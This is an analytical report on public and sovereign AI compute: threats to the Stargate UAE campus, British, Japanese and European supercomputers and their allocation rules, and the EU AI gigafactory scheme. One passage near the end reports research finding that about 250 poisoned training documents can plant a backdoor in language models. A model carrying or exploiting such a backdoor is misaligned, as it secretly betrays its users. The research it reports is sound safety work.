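In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. Also in March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared sites linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets. The companies included Oracle and Cisco, both partners in Stargate UAE.

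A month later, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate itself. It included a map showing the site next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that a ceasefire later collapsed.

Reuters reported on 11 September that the Emirates were revising the plan for the campus. Its report, which The Straits Times carried, relies on six unnamed people, among them an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. They described a change from one campus to several sites around the country. Officials were considering:

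- air defences against drones and missiles, including electronic jamming
- underground halls, with the most sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, inside mountains
- blast-resistant concrete
- additional backup power and cooling

Two of the sources expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site with better protection. That phase includes all of Stargate UAE, so the changes would mostly affect the other 4 gigawatts. G42 told Reuters that construction was on schedule and that it continually reviews the details for security and resilience.

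Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the revised plan or how it would affect cost and schedule. Epoch AI forecasts a full gigawatt in January 2028, but its forecast relies on a satellite image taken four months before the attacks, so the schedule remains uncertain.

The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that basic protection, such as perimeter walls and shielding for servers, could add roughly 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre. For Stargate UAE, that would be $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for the project. The added cost would be lower if the percentage applies only to the buildings, since chips account for much of the $37.9 billion. Tunnels and missile defences would cost extra.

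Splitting the campus into dispersed sites would also make it better suited to inference (answering users' questions) than to training. In a large training run, thousands of chips continually exchange results, which is easiest when they are close together. Chips used for inference can work in separate buildings with little loss. Each site could still be large enough to train a model of its own.

It is hard to tell how much the war has deterred tenants. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran tried to frighten investors and failed. It counts 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned AI capacity in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but these are announcements and national targets, which are easy to leave in place. OpenAI's new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November are better evidence, since they show that the largest tenant has not withdrawn.

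An analyst quoted by The Washington Post expects the hyperscalers to hedge by spreading their data centres more widely around the world. He says the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term contracts from these companies. Gulf officials had shown some caution about demand before the war. According to Just Security, Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over training new models, and the Emirati AI minister had said his country would not build "blindly" ahead of demand.

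### Electricity

At full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. If it drew 5 gigawatts all year, it would use:

**5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = about 44 terawatt-hours a year**

If that is a quarter, the whole country uses about 175 terawatt-hours a year, or 20 gigawatts on average. The stages of the project then compare as follows:

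| Stage | Power | Electricity per year | Relative to current national demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 0.2 GW | 1.8 TWh | 1% |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 5% |
| Full campus | 5 GW | 44 TWh | 25% |

If the 5-gigawatt figure covers only IT power, overheads could raise the campus's maximum draw to 7 gigawatts. But average use of 60–80% of that maximum would reduce its average draw to 4.2–5.6 gigawatts, or 21–28% of national demand, so the two corrections roughly cancel out.

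The full campus would use slightly more electricity than the Emirates' only nuclear plant, Barakah, produces. Barakah's four reactors have a combined capacity of 5.6 gigawatts and generate about 40 terawatt-hours a year. Homes and businesses already use that electricity, and the plant took 12 years to build. Solar power with batteries is a faster option. Masdar, a state-owned energy company, is building a solar plant in Abu Dhabi that should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. That would be enough for Stargate UAE but only a fifth of what the full campus would need, and other customers will want the electricity too. Gas plants would have to supply much of the rest, unless the country builds several more solar plants of this kind.

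The grid must also carry the power to the right places. South Korea, which helped build Barakah, has agreed to help with a grid for the Stargate project, according to Semafor. If the government spreads the remaining 4 gigawatts around the country, each site will need its own connection and backup supply. Electricity is a serious constraint on the 5-gigawatt target, but it probably hasn't kept the first 200 megawatts from starting, because a country that averages 20 gigawatts can usually supply another 1%.

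### Whether owning licensed chips makes a state sovereign

Chips owned by G42 and the UAE government count as sovereign if sovereignty means only local location and ownership. The US government can refuse to export more chips to Abu Dhabi, but it can't easily take back those already there. If G42's exemption lapsed in April 2027, the company would still have the chips it had already received, in a building under Emirati law, and they could run for years. The UAE government can also buy chips without G42. Its agencies, including the defence ministry, can import them without a licence, and their exemption has no expiry date.

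American export rules still apply to G42's chips after delivery. The licence requirement covers transfers within the Emirates as well as imports, so G42 can sell its chips to another Emirati company only if that company is on the exempt list or gets a licence. G42 must also keep the chips in an environment that the US government approved, and American officials expect to see who uses them. G42 therefore needs American consent over who buys or uses its chips, which an owner would normally decide alone.

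G42 could break these conditions, but it would risk losing access to new chips, and its existing chips quickly lose relative value. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing three- to fourfold a year, so a fleet that stopped growing would fall to between a ninth and a sixteenth of its former size relative to theirs in two years. The Emirates also have no second supplier ready. Al Otaiba said in May that the country was "all in on American tech" and was not diversifying.

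A Gulf state could therefore use the chips it already has for a single large project, such as training a national model, even if the US government objected. Keeping pace with a frontier lab's research would require new chips every year, so the argument that the campuses do not give the state sovereignty is stronger in a comparison with the labs.

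## Public research computers in Britain, Japan and Europe, and how their time is shared out

Public bodies in Britain, Japan and the European Union own AI supercomputers and let researchers apply for time on them. No company the size of OpenAI rents these computers on a long contract, so the owners can decide who uses the chips. They mostly divide the time among many projects. On Isambard-AI, the main computer in Britain's programme, the largest award to a named recipient appears to be one million GPU-hours, or about 114 chips running for a year.

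The main machines compare as follows in late 2026:

| Machine | Chips | H100e | GPU-hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, Germany | about 24,000 GH200 | 24,000 | 210 million |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 H200 | 6,128 | 53.7 million |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 GH200 | 5,448 | 47.7 million |
| Zenith, Britain | at least 576 MI355X | at least 1,460 | at least 5.0 million |

Nvidia's GH200 and H200 have the same 8-bit rate as the H100, so each counts as one H100e despite having more memory. The last column is calculated as if every chip ran all year, which never happens in practice.

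### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), gives free computing time to universities, small companies and public bodies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, runs it with the science ministry.

Isambard-AI opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025 and cost £225 million, according to the university's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. It has 5,448 chips (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*), spread across 1,362 nodes (servers) with four chips each (Lockwood, *Isambard AI*).

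The programme's other original machine was Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. It has 1,024 Intel Max 1550 chips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government guide last updated in June 2026. That is about 430 H100e by the chips' 16-bit rate, or twice that by their 8-bit integer rate. Cambridge University Hospitals describes a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, as Dawn's replacement, and UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on its application page for small companies on 15 October 2026.

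Zenith has eight AMD MI355X chips per node and opened to its first users in August 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The June 2026 TOP500 list gives the machine 156,672 cores. The ranking counts each MI355X's 256 compute units as cores, and each node also has 128 ordinary processor cores, making 8 × 256 + 128 = 2,176 cores per node. The machine in the test therefore had 72 nodes, or 576 AI chips. At 2.54 H100e each, they come to about 1,460 H100e.

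The true figure could be higher because operators sometimes leave nodes out of a ranking test. Isambard-AI's first ranking run used 1,260 of its 1,362 nodes. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that Zenith has roughly six times Dawn's performance. If this means peak speed, Zenith has at least 2,600 H100e, and Isambard-AI and Zenith together would have about 8,000 rather than 6,900.

### The twentyfold target

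In January 2025 the British government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and later committed an extra £1 billion to the expansion. Isambard-AI was not yet open when the government set the target, so it is unclear whether the starting point includes it. The target is about 120,000 H100e if the starting point includes both Isambard-AI and Dawn, but between 9,000 and 17,000 if it includes only Dawn, in which case Britain would already be close to the lower figure. The larger target is the more natural reading, since AIRR launched as a service only when Isambard-AI opened.

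Most of the growth is to come from a new £750 million machine. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the science ministry's call for a host, sets out two phases. The first needs up to 10 megawatts and should start in early 2028. The second brings the total to 20–30 megawatts by the financial year 2029/30. If all of that power went to Rubin chips, it would support 71,000 to 106,000 H100e, or somewhat fewer because cooling uses some of the power. Added to the present machines, this would bring AIRR near the larger target, and chips sold in 2029 will probably do more per megawatt than Rubin.

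But DSIT has set aside £400 million of the new machine's budget for specialised inference hardware rather than chips suited to training. That includes £150 million for new designs that it promises to buy in advance. The other £350 million must pay for conventional AI chips, the data centre and its infrastructure. Epoch AI's figures for the whole of Stargate UAE imply a cost of roughly $19,000 per H100e, and at that price £350 million would buy about 25,000 H100e. Britain could therefore nominally meet its target while increasing its capacity for training large models only four- or fivefold.

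A second £750 million machine, in Edinburgh, will be the next national supercomputer for general science. DSIT treats it as separate from AIRR. Builders started on the site in June 2026 and should finish in autumn 2027, according to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. EPCC expects the machine to have thousands of processors and reach at least one exaFLOP/s, about 50 times the speed of the current national machine. The exaFLOP/s figure probably refers to the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations, so it doesn't convert to H100e.

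AIRR is also starting to rent computing power. In July 2026 it opened a one-week application window for a pilot that gives researchers credits to spend with commercial cloud companies, according to *Cloud access call*. The pilot adds no chips to the state's own stock.

### Machines in Japan and the European Union

The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a Japanese public research body, runs ABCI. According to the operator's documentation, the current version, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 H200 chips, eight to a node. ABCI's *Computing Resource* rates each of the 766 nodes at 8,122 "AI-TFLOPS" in 16-bit arithmetic. Eight H200s have a dense 16-bit rate of about 7,900 teraFLOP/s, and the node's ordinary processors presumably supply the rest, so the operator has used the dense rate. By this measure, the whole machine reaches 6.2 exaflops.

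Japan's next big public computer is FugakuNEXT, which the research institute RIKEN, working with Fujitsu and Nvidia, plans to open around 2030. It will succeed Fugaku, a general-purpose supercomputer, rather than ABCI. RIKEN's target of 600 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity equals about 152,000 H100e, or 25 times ABCI 3.0. Japan also subsidises companies that build AI data centres, but the state does not own the chips in them.

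Jupiter, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, has more than three times as many H100e as Isambard-AI and Zenith together. EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, paid about half the cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. EuroHPC and the German funders also divide the machine's time, so researchers can apply to EuroHPC or through the German system.

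EuroHPC's AI Factories are centres that combine access to a public supercomputer with training, data and technical help, mainly for start-ups and small companies. EuroHPC had chosen 19 of them by October 2025. Some use machines that already existed and others are getting new ones. (The planned AI gigafactories are a separate scheme.)

One of the new machines is LUMI-AI in Finland. EuroHPC awarded the €387 million contract for it to a group led by Bull, a French computer maker that the French government had recently renationalised (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). At Stargate UAE's cost per H100e, that sum would buy roughly 15,000 to 25,000 H100e. The estimate is very rough, because the Stargate figure includes buildings and a supercomputer contract may include years of maintenance.

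### Converting an award into chips

Agencies grant time in GPU-hours, which anyone can turn into a number of chips by dividing by the hours in a year:

**chips held for a year = GPU-hours ÷ 8,760**

A project that has to use its time sooner has more chips for a shorter period. An award of 20,000 GPU-hours equals 2.3 chips for a year, or about nine for three months. The table applies the formula to the size classes in Britain and to several projects on Isambard-AI:

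| Award or project | GPU-hours | Chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway award (maximum) | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Rapid Access award | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Financial forecasting models, Manchester and UCL | 50,000 | 5.7 |
| Innovator award (maximum) | 150,000 | 17 |
| Video models of human movement, Bristol | 180,000 so far | 21 |
| UK-LLM, UCL | over 500,000 so far | over 57 |
| Cosine, coding models | 500,000 | 57 |
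| Prima Mente, models for brain disease | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| AI Open Access award (maximum) | 1,400,000 | 160 |

Most projects get far less than the larger awards in the table. The University of Bristol counts around 1,000 projects in Isambard-AI's first year. If the machine had run without a break, the average project would have had 47,700 GPU-hours, equivalent to using between five and six chips nonstop for a year. The typical project probably had fewer, because a few large awards raise the average.

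The amount of computing in a GPU-hour depends on the machine. UKRI offers small companies 20,000 GPU-hours on either Isambard-AI or Zenith, but an hour on one of Zenith's AMD chips provides 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an hour on one of Isambard-AI's chips. A company that can adapt its software to AMD chips can therefore get much more computing from the same award.

A larger award of GPU-hours can provide less computing power if the chips are slower. In 2024 four European companies each won about two million GPU-hours in the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition backed by the European Commission. Each award was twice the size of Prima Mente's and equal to 228 chips running for a year. But one winner, the Latvian company Tilde, used its time on the older LUMI machine in Finland, whose AMD MI250X chips count for only about 0.19 H100e each. Its two million hours equalled about 44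 H100e for a year, less than Cosine's half-million hours on Isambard-AI.

### How an application works in Britain

The most ambitious scientific projects apply through AI Open Access. *AI open access call* (2026), which closed on 17 July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about 17% of what the machine can supply in a year. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use within 6 or 12 months. The total would cover five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum.

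The call was open to researchers and AI developers in British universities, companies, public bodies and other organisations. The leader of an academic project had to be employed at lecturer level or above. Proposals had to fit the government's priorities for AI in science, such as medical research, fusion energy, materials and quantum technology. A team that wanted to train a general-purpose language model would have had to present it as a tool for scientific discovery.

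After UKRI checks that a proposal is eligible, the applicants judge one another. Each of them receives up to five rival proposals to score, and UKRI automatically rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the reviewing deadline. UKRI assigns proposals from a different pool of applicants, so nobody can improve their own ranking by marking a competitor down. Reviewers assess four things:

- how well the project fits the priority areas and how credible its results would be
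- its ambition and novelty, or whether it opens up an opportunity that would not exist without AIRR
- the team's previous use of GPUs and its need for more of them
- how it would handle ethical questions

The scores put each proposal into one of three tiers. UKRI gives time to the top tier first, then to the middle tier until the hours run out. When there aren't enough hours for every proposal in a tier, it chooses partly by lottery. Only proposals that reviewers consider strong can enter the lottery, so it decides between projects that the scores cannot reliably separate.

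Successful applicants pay no fee and receive no money. Academic teams have no further costs to declare, but companies must show that they are paying for part of the project. For a small company, the free compute may make up at most 70% of eligible costs in a feasibility study or industrial research, and at most 45% in experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. If UKRI valued an H100e-hour at $1.20 to $1.50, the price range of long commercial contracts in 2025, the maximum award would be worth $1.7 million to $2.1 million. A small company using that award for experimental development would need to spend about $2.1 million to $2.6 million of its own money.

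Winning applicants have usage quotas, and the government can pause their access for high-priority projects or urgent national needs.

The smaller routes are much quicker. Gateway awards are for people new to AI supercomputers and for testing software. Rapid Access is for small companies, which are promised access within two weeks of applying. Officials check that the project is in scope, that the compute would add value and that the company's paperwork raises no concerns. A company that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%. The larger Innovator route, which closed in January 2026, had 2 million GPU-hours to distribute in awards of 50,000 to 150,000, according to UKRI. Another call, for AI in science, offered awards of 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*.

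### Compute as an investment

Start-ups can instead apply to the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million government programme that acts like a venture capital firm and offers up to 1 million GPU-hours per company. *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, a government press release from April 2026, names the first six recipients: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. The fund chose them for their strategic relevance, technical quality, growth potential and need for compute.

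The companies pay nothing for the computing, but the state's fund has a right of first refusal on future investments in several of them. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reports that Cosine's is an option to take part in its next funding round. If the company does well, taxpayers could share in the profit, which they could not do with an ordinary research grant.

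Demand for Isambard-AI has far exceeded its capacity. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even with no other users. The fund responded by doubling the compute available to its start-ups. The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, or 38 chips for a year, so most applicants were asking for far less than a frontier lab uses. But the maximum of 1 million GPU-hours may have discouraged companies with bigger plans, so the requests are an imperfect measure of what British start-ups would do with more compute.

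### Fees in Japan and size classes in Europe

ABCI charges its users, which makes it more like a cloud service than a grant programme. Universities and companies buy points and spend them on the nodes they use. AIST sets the terms each financial year. ABCI announced a 10% cut in fees for 2022 and reminded existing users to reapply before the year began. AIST has a separate procedure for joint research partners.

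Charging a fee allocates time without a panel of reviewers and lets a company with money use the machine at short notice, but it favours applicants with money over those with good ideas and small budgets. AIST partly offset this in 2023 with a programme that reserved blocks of ABCI for teams building large language models.

EuroHPC introduced three access routes for companies when the AI Factories opened to users in 2025. "Playground" gives newcomers up to 5,000 GPU-hours, and "Fast Lane" gives more experienced users up to 50,000. Both need only a short application and are meant to give access within days. "Large Scale" is for anything above 50,000 GPU-hours, and independent experts review the proposals. Start-ups and small companies pay nothing for computing time used for research and innovation. Academic scientists apply through separate calls, the largest of which are for projects that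 need a substantial part of a machine.

The small European awards are close in size to the British ones. A company that uses a full Fast Lane award over three months has about 23 chips, compared with nine for a British company on Rapid Access. Twenty-three chips are one thousandth of Jupiter.

### What researchers have trained

If a training run achieves 40% of a GH200's 16-bit speed, an award of one million GPU-hours provides about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4% of the 38 × 10²⁴ used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By the formula used earlier for the Gulf models (six operations per parameter per token), that is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens or one with 70 billion on 3.4 trillion.

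Most language models from public machines in Japan and Europe needed less than that:

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Relative to Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-13B (2023) | ABCI, Japan | 13 billion | 1.5 trillion | 0.12 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Poro 34B (2024) | LUMI, Finland | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 0.20 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| Teuken-7B (2024) | JUWELS, Germany | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 0.17 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% |
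| EuroLLM-9B (2024) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 0.22 × 10²⁴ | 0.6% |
| TildeOpen (2025) | LUMI, Finland | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 0.36 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 17% |

JUWELS is Jupiter's predecessor at Jülich. Researchers in Tokyo used ABCI to make the Swallow models by training Meta's Llama models further on Japanese text. The largest Swallow model has 70 billion parameters. Further training takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train a model of the same size from scratch.

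Apertus, a model trained by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, is the exception. Training ran on up to 4,096 GH200 chips at once and used about 6 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 685 chips running for a year and six times Prima Mente's award. The centre, which owns the machine, was a partner in the project and treated the model as a national undertaking, so the team didn't have to compete for time under the usual limit on allocation size.

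The University of Bristol lists UK-LLM among the first language models trained from scratch on Isambard-AI. The team at University College London is building models that handle Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish as well as English. The university's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* adds that such work was not possible in Britain before the machine opened. That is presumably true of university researchers, but Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was training large models long before 2025.

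The largest known model trained on Isambard-AI is Pleiades 2. Prima Mente, which develops blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, trained it to find subgroups of patients who may need different treatments. The University of Bristol says it has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 80 trillion tokens. These figures are inconsistent with the project's award of one million GPU-hours. If every parameter had processed every token, training would have taken 48 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than Llama 3.1 405B took and about 34 times what the award provides. It would have occupied all of Isambard-AI for more than eight months.

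The model may use only a small part of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do, or the 80 trillion may be the size of the data collection rather than the amount used in training. Prima Mente may also have used other computers. Whatever the reason, the parameter count makes the model sound much closer to the frontier than one million GPU-hours would allow.

Cosine's project is also smaller than its description suggests. Hazell calls Lumen Sovereign, which Cosine planned to deliver in late 2026, a frontier coding model. Cosine's 500,000 GPU-hours provide about 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 2% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That could be enough to train a small model from scratch or to do a good deal of further training on an existing open model. A coding model built on an open model might still be very useful to the banks and defence companies advising Cosine, but the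 open model's developer would have supplied most of the compute.

Some of the most influential work on Isambard-AI has involved small models. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used it to study how an attacker could plant a backdoor, or hidden weakness, in a language model by adding malicious documents to its training data. Around 250 documents were enough at every model size tested, up to 13 billion parameters, although the researchers had expected larger models to need proportionally more. Geodesic Research trained models on text that showed AI behaving well or badly, and found that examples of good behaviour strongly affected how a model behaved when they made up 0.1% of the data. OpenAI later used Geodesic's data in its own experiments.

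### Many small awards or a few large ones

Supporters of small awards can point to the variety of results. The financial forecasting team used 50,000 GPU-hours to build over 600 models, or about 80 GPU-hours each. Other groups have used Isambard-AI to detect illness in dairy cows and help pathologists find cancer. Several of these projects use patient records that hospitals would be reluctant to send to a foreign cloud company. The University of Bristol, which runs the machine, chose these examples, so they illustrate successful projects but don't show how often projects succeed. But the university also reports that every call has been oversubscribed, which suggests that many researchers have no better alternative.

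Small awards also spread the risk. Nobody can reliably pick the best of 200 proposals, and a failed project of 50,000 GPU-hours uses only about 0.1% of the machine's annual capacity, while a failed large training run could use half. Extra compute probably also helps a university group with four chips more than a company that can already rent a thousand.

The argument against dividing public computers among many small projects is that no combination of them amounts to frontier research. A team with 114 chips can study models a few generations behind the best ones, but not effects that appear only at larger scales. It also loses its chips when a six-month award ends, just as it has learned to use the machine, and its next award may depend on a lottery. Researchers at a frontier lab can follow a promising small experiment with one ten times larger without applying to a new panel.

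Hazell's argument for public compute strengthens the objection to dividing it among many small projects. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for all customers after an American export order barred foreign nationals from using them. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, concludes that a country that rents its AI from abroad leaves someone else with "the off switch". To protect itself from such a cut-off, a country needs a model good enough to replace the foreign one. Hundreds of small projects in medicine and farming may be valuable, but they do not produce such a model.

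Concentrating Isambard-AI's time on one large project would gain Britain little at the frontier, because the machine is too small. Repeating the training run for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 27 million GPU-hours, or nearly seven months of the whole machine, and would displace some 560 average projects. Britain would then have a model equal to one that Meta gave away in 2024. The criticism is therefore better aimed at the size of Isambard-AI than at the way UKRI shares it out.

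Jupiter's owners have a harder choice. The whole machine could repeat the same run in about 46 days, and it has three quarters as many chips (24,000) as Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, the company's largest disclosed run of 2025. Reserving a quarter of Jupiter for one team all year would give the team about 53 million GPU-hours, almost nine times what Apertus needed, and leave more than 150 million for everyone else. The team could then train a model well beyond anything in the table and still run many of the experiments that should come before the training run.

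## European AI gigafactories and other schemes that share the cost with companies

The European Union hopes to get companies to build up to seven large AI computing sites, called "AI gigafactories", by promising to buy some of their computing time in advance. The companies would raise most of the money, run the sites and sell the rest of the time. No gigafactory exists yet. Bidding for the three largest closed on 3 December 2026, and bidding for the other four runs until February 2027. The first site could open around mid-2028. South Korea, India, Japan and Britain also share costs with companies. Some of their schemes already have working chips, but the state's right to use them varies a lot.

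A government can share costs by helping to buy the chips or by promising to buy computing time later, an arrangement known as off-take. If it helps to buy the chips, it may lose the money when a project fails. Under off-take, it pays nothing until the machine works. The company must then raise all the money up front, but it can show lenders a contract with a customer that is unlikely to go bankrupt.

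### From InvestAI to the 2026 call

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. The plan set aside €20 billion for sites with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each. By June 2025, an informal call for interest had drawn 76 responses by the Commission's count (77 according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*), with proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. The responses were not binding, so they showed interest more than demand. They still encouraged the Commission, which raised the planned number of sites from five to seven, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*.

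The budget also grew. The €20 billion is now only the private contribution, and the EU and its member states may add up to €10 billion.

The EU first had to extend the mandate of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking beyond public supercomputers, which it did in January 2026 through Regulation 2026/150. The regulation limits the EU's contribution to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and requires member states to at least match it. It allows both up-front payments and off-take. EuroHPC at first expected to let each group of bidders choose between them, but the final call offers only off-take.

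### How the EU, member states and companies split the cost

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) divides the programme into two lots, each with two phases. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists the countries taking part in each.

| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
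|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 units | 40,000 units |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 units | 100,000 units |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Main participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

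A "unit" is EuroHPC's own version of the H100-equivalent. Eight more countries, among them Sweden, Ireland and Estonia, contribute to Lot 1.

If the EU and the member states each pay 17% of the equipment cost, the companies must pay the other 66%, as well as the cost of the building, electricity and staff. Lockwood remarks that this looks more like a subsidy for private business than like the EU's usual public supercomputers, whose cost EuroHPC and the host countries split evenly. Whether it is a subsidy depends on the price the public bodies pay for their computing hours. If they pay the market rate, the companies gain certainty but receive no subsidy. EuroHPC wants a discount for buying in bulk, and it scores bids partly on price.

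Most of the public money is not yet available. The EU has committed €1 billion, enough for phase 1 at all seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028–2034, which the member states and the European Parliament are still negotiating.

The 17% limit also makes the maximum grants hard to reach. A large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU, and a medium one €2.9 billion to receive €500 million. EuroHPC estimates the total investment at €4–5 billion or more per site. A large site that spent €5 billion on equipment alone would get at most €850 million.

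### What the public money buys

The EU and the member states get computing time for five years from the day a site opens. The contract fixes prices and budgets, so the public share depends on how many hours the money buys. The minimum public budget for a medium site in phase 1 is €200 million, or €40 million a year. At the 2025 contract prices of $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour and an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, the annual budget would pay for 3,500 to 4,400 H100e running all year. A large site's budget would pay for twice as many.

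On the same assumptions, the public bodies would have 35,000 to 44,000 H100e across all seven sites in phase 1. If the full €10 billion were available and they spent it over five years, they would have 175,000 to 219,000. The real numbers will probably be lower, because the price covers software and support as well as chips.

Much of the public computing time is unsuited to training new models. In phase 1, half of the public time at medium sites and 40% at large ones goes to ready-made services, such as access to existing language models. EuroHPC intends these services for public administrations and small companies without AI specialists. The rest of the public time is for developers who want to train or adapt models themselves.

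Training a very large model also requires many chips at once. When public bodies ask for "a single, undivided allocation" for such work, the companies must make their best efforts to provide it, but only by mutual agreement. A commercial customer with a firm contract could therefore come first.

EuroHPC and the member states each decide who uses their own share of the computing time. A country without a gigafactory can still buy time on one if it signed the joint purchasing agreement.

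### How much compute a gigafactory would have

The call requires less computing power than the 100,000 latest chips per site originally promised. The minimum is 100,000 H100-equivalents for a large site and 75,000 for a medium one, and each current chip counts as several H100s. A large site could meet the requirement with fewer than 14,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

EuroHPC's unit also differs from the H100e used elsewhere in this comparison, because it takes memory speed into account. For each number format, EuroHPC combines the chip's arithmetic rate with the rate at which memory can supply the data:

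**score = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ memory-limited rate + 1 ÷ arithmetic rate)**

In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100's two rates are 1,675 and 1,979 teraFLOP/s, which give a score of 907. EuroHPC then averages the scores across formats, weighting 8-bit at 37.5%, 16-bit at 35%, 4-bit at 22.5% and 32-bit at 5%. The H100's weighted average is 501, and a chip's value in units is its own weighted average divided by 501.

The number of H100e behind 100,000 units depends on the chip:

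| Chip | Units per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200 rack) | 3.44 | 29,100 | 74,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300 rack) | 4.55 | 22,000 | 56,000 |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin rack) | 7.26 | 13,800 | 122,000 |

Blackwell and the newer Blackwell Ultra have the same 8-bit speed, but Blackwell Ultra scores higher in EuroHPC's measure, mainly because it is faster in 4-bit arithmetic. Oddly, a Blackwell Ultra chip counts for 3.02 units when listed singly as a B300 but 4.55 in a GB300 rack, so choosing the rack can cut the number of chips a bidder needs by a third.

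Rubin is the most sensible assumption for sites opening in 2028, since the call rewards recent hardware. It gives these totals:

| Assumption | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 minimum | 30,000 H100e | 49,000 H100e | 268,000 H100e |
| Phase 2 minimum | 91,000 H100e | 122,000 H100e | 731,000 H100e |
| Phase 2 minimum power, filled with Rubin chips | 425,000 H100e | 531,000 H100e | 3.3 million H100e |

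The last row is much higher because EuroHPC asks for far more electricity than the minimum number of Rubin chips would need. Medium sites must eventually have 120 megawatts of IT power and large ones 150, unless bidders can justify proposing less. Those figures fit actual H100s, since 100,000 of them need about 145 megawatts, while 100,000 units of Rubin chips would need only about 34.

An estimate based on the budget falls between the extremes. If companies and governments spent the full €30 billion at roughly $19,000 per H100e, the figure implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, they could build about 1.8 million H100e. That is a better estimate of what the plan could achieve if everyone pays, but the minimum of 731,000 is a better guide to what the companies would be obliged to provide.

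The scoring gives bidders some reason to exceed the minimum, but not by much, because points for size stop at 100,000 units for a medium site and 200,000 for a large one. During the informal call, the French cloud company Scaleway announced AION, a consortium planning the equivalent of over 288,000 H100s and about 200 megawatts, according to BeBeez. France is in Lot 1, so most of that capacity would earn AION no extra points and no EU money beyond the fixed maximum.

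### Bids and opening dates

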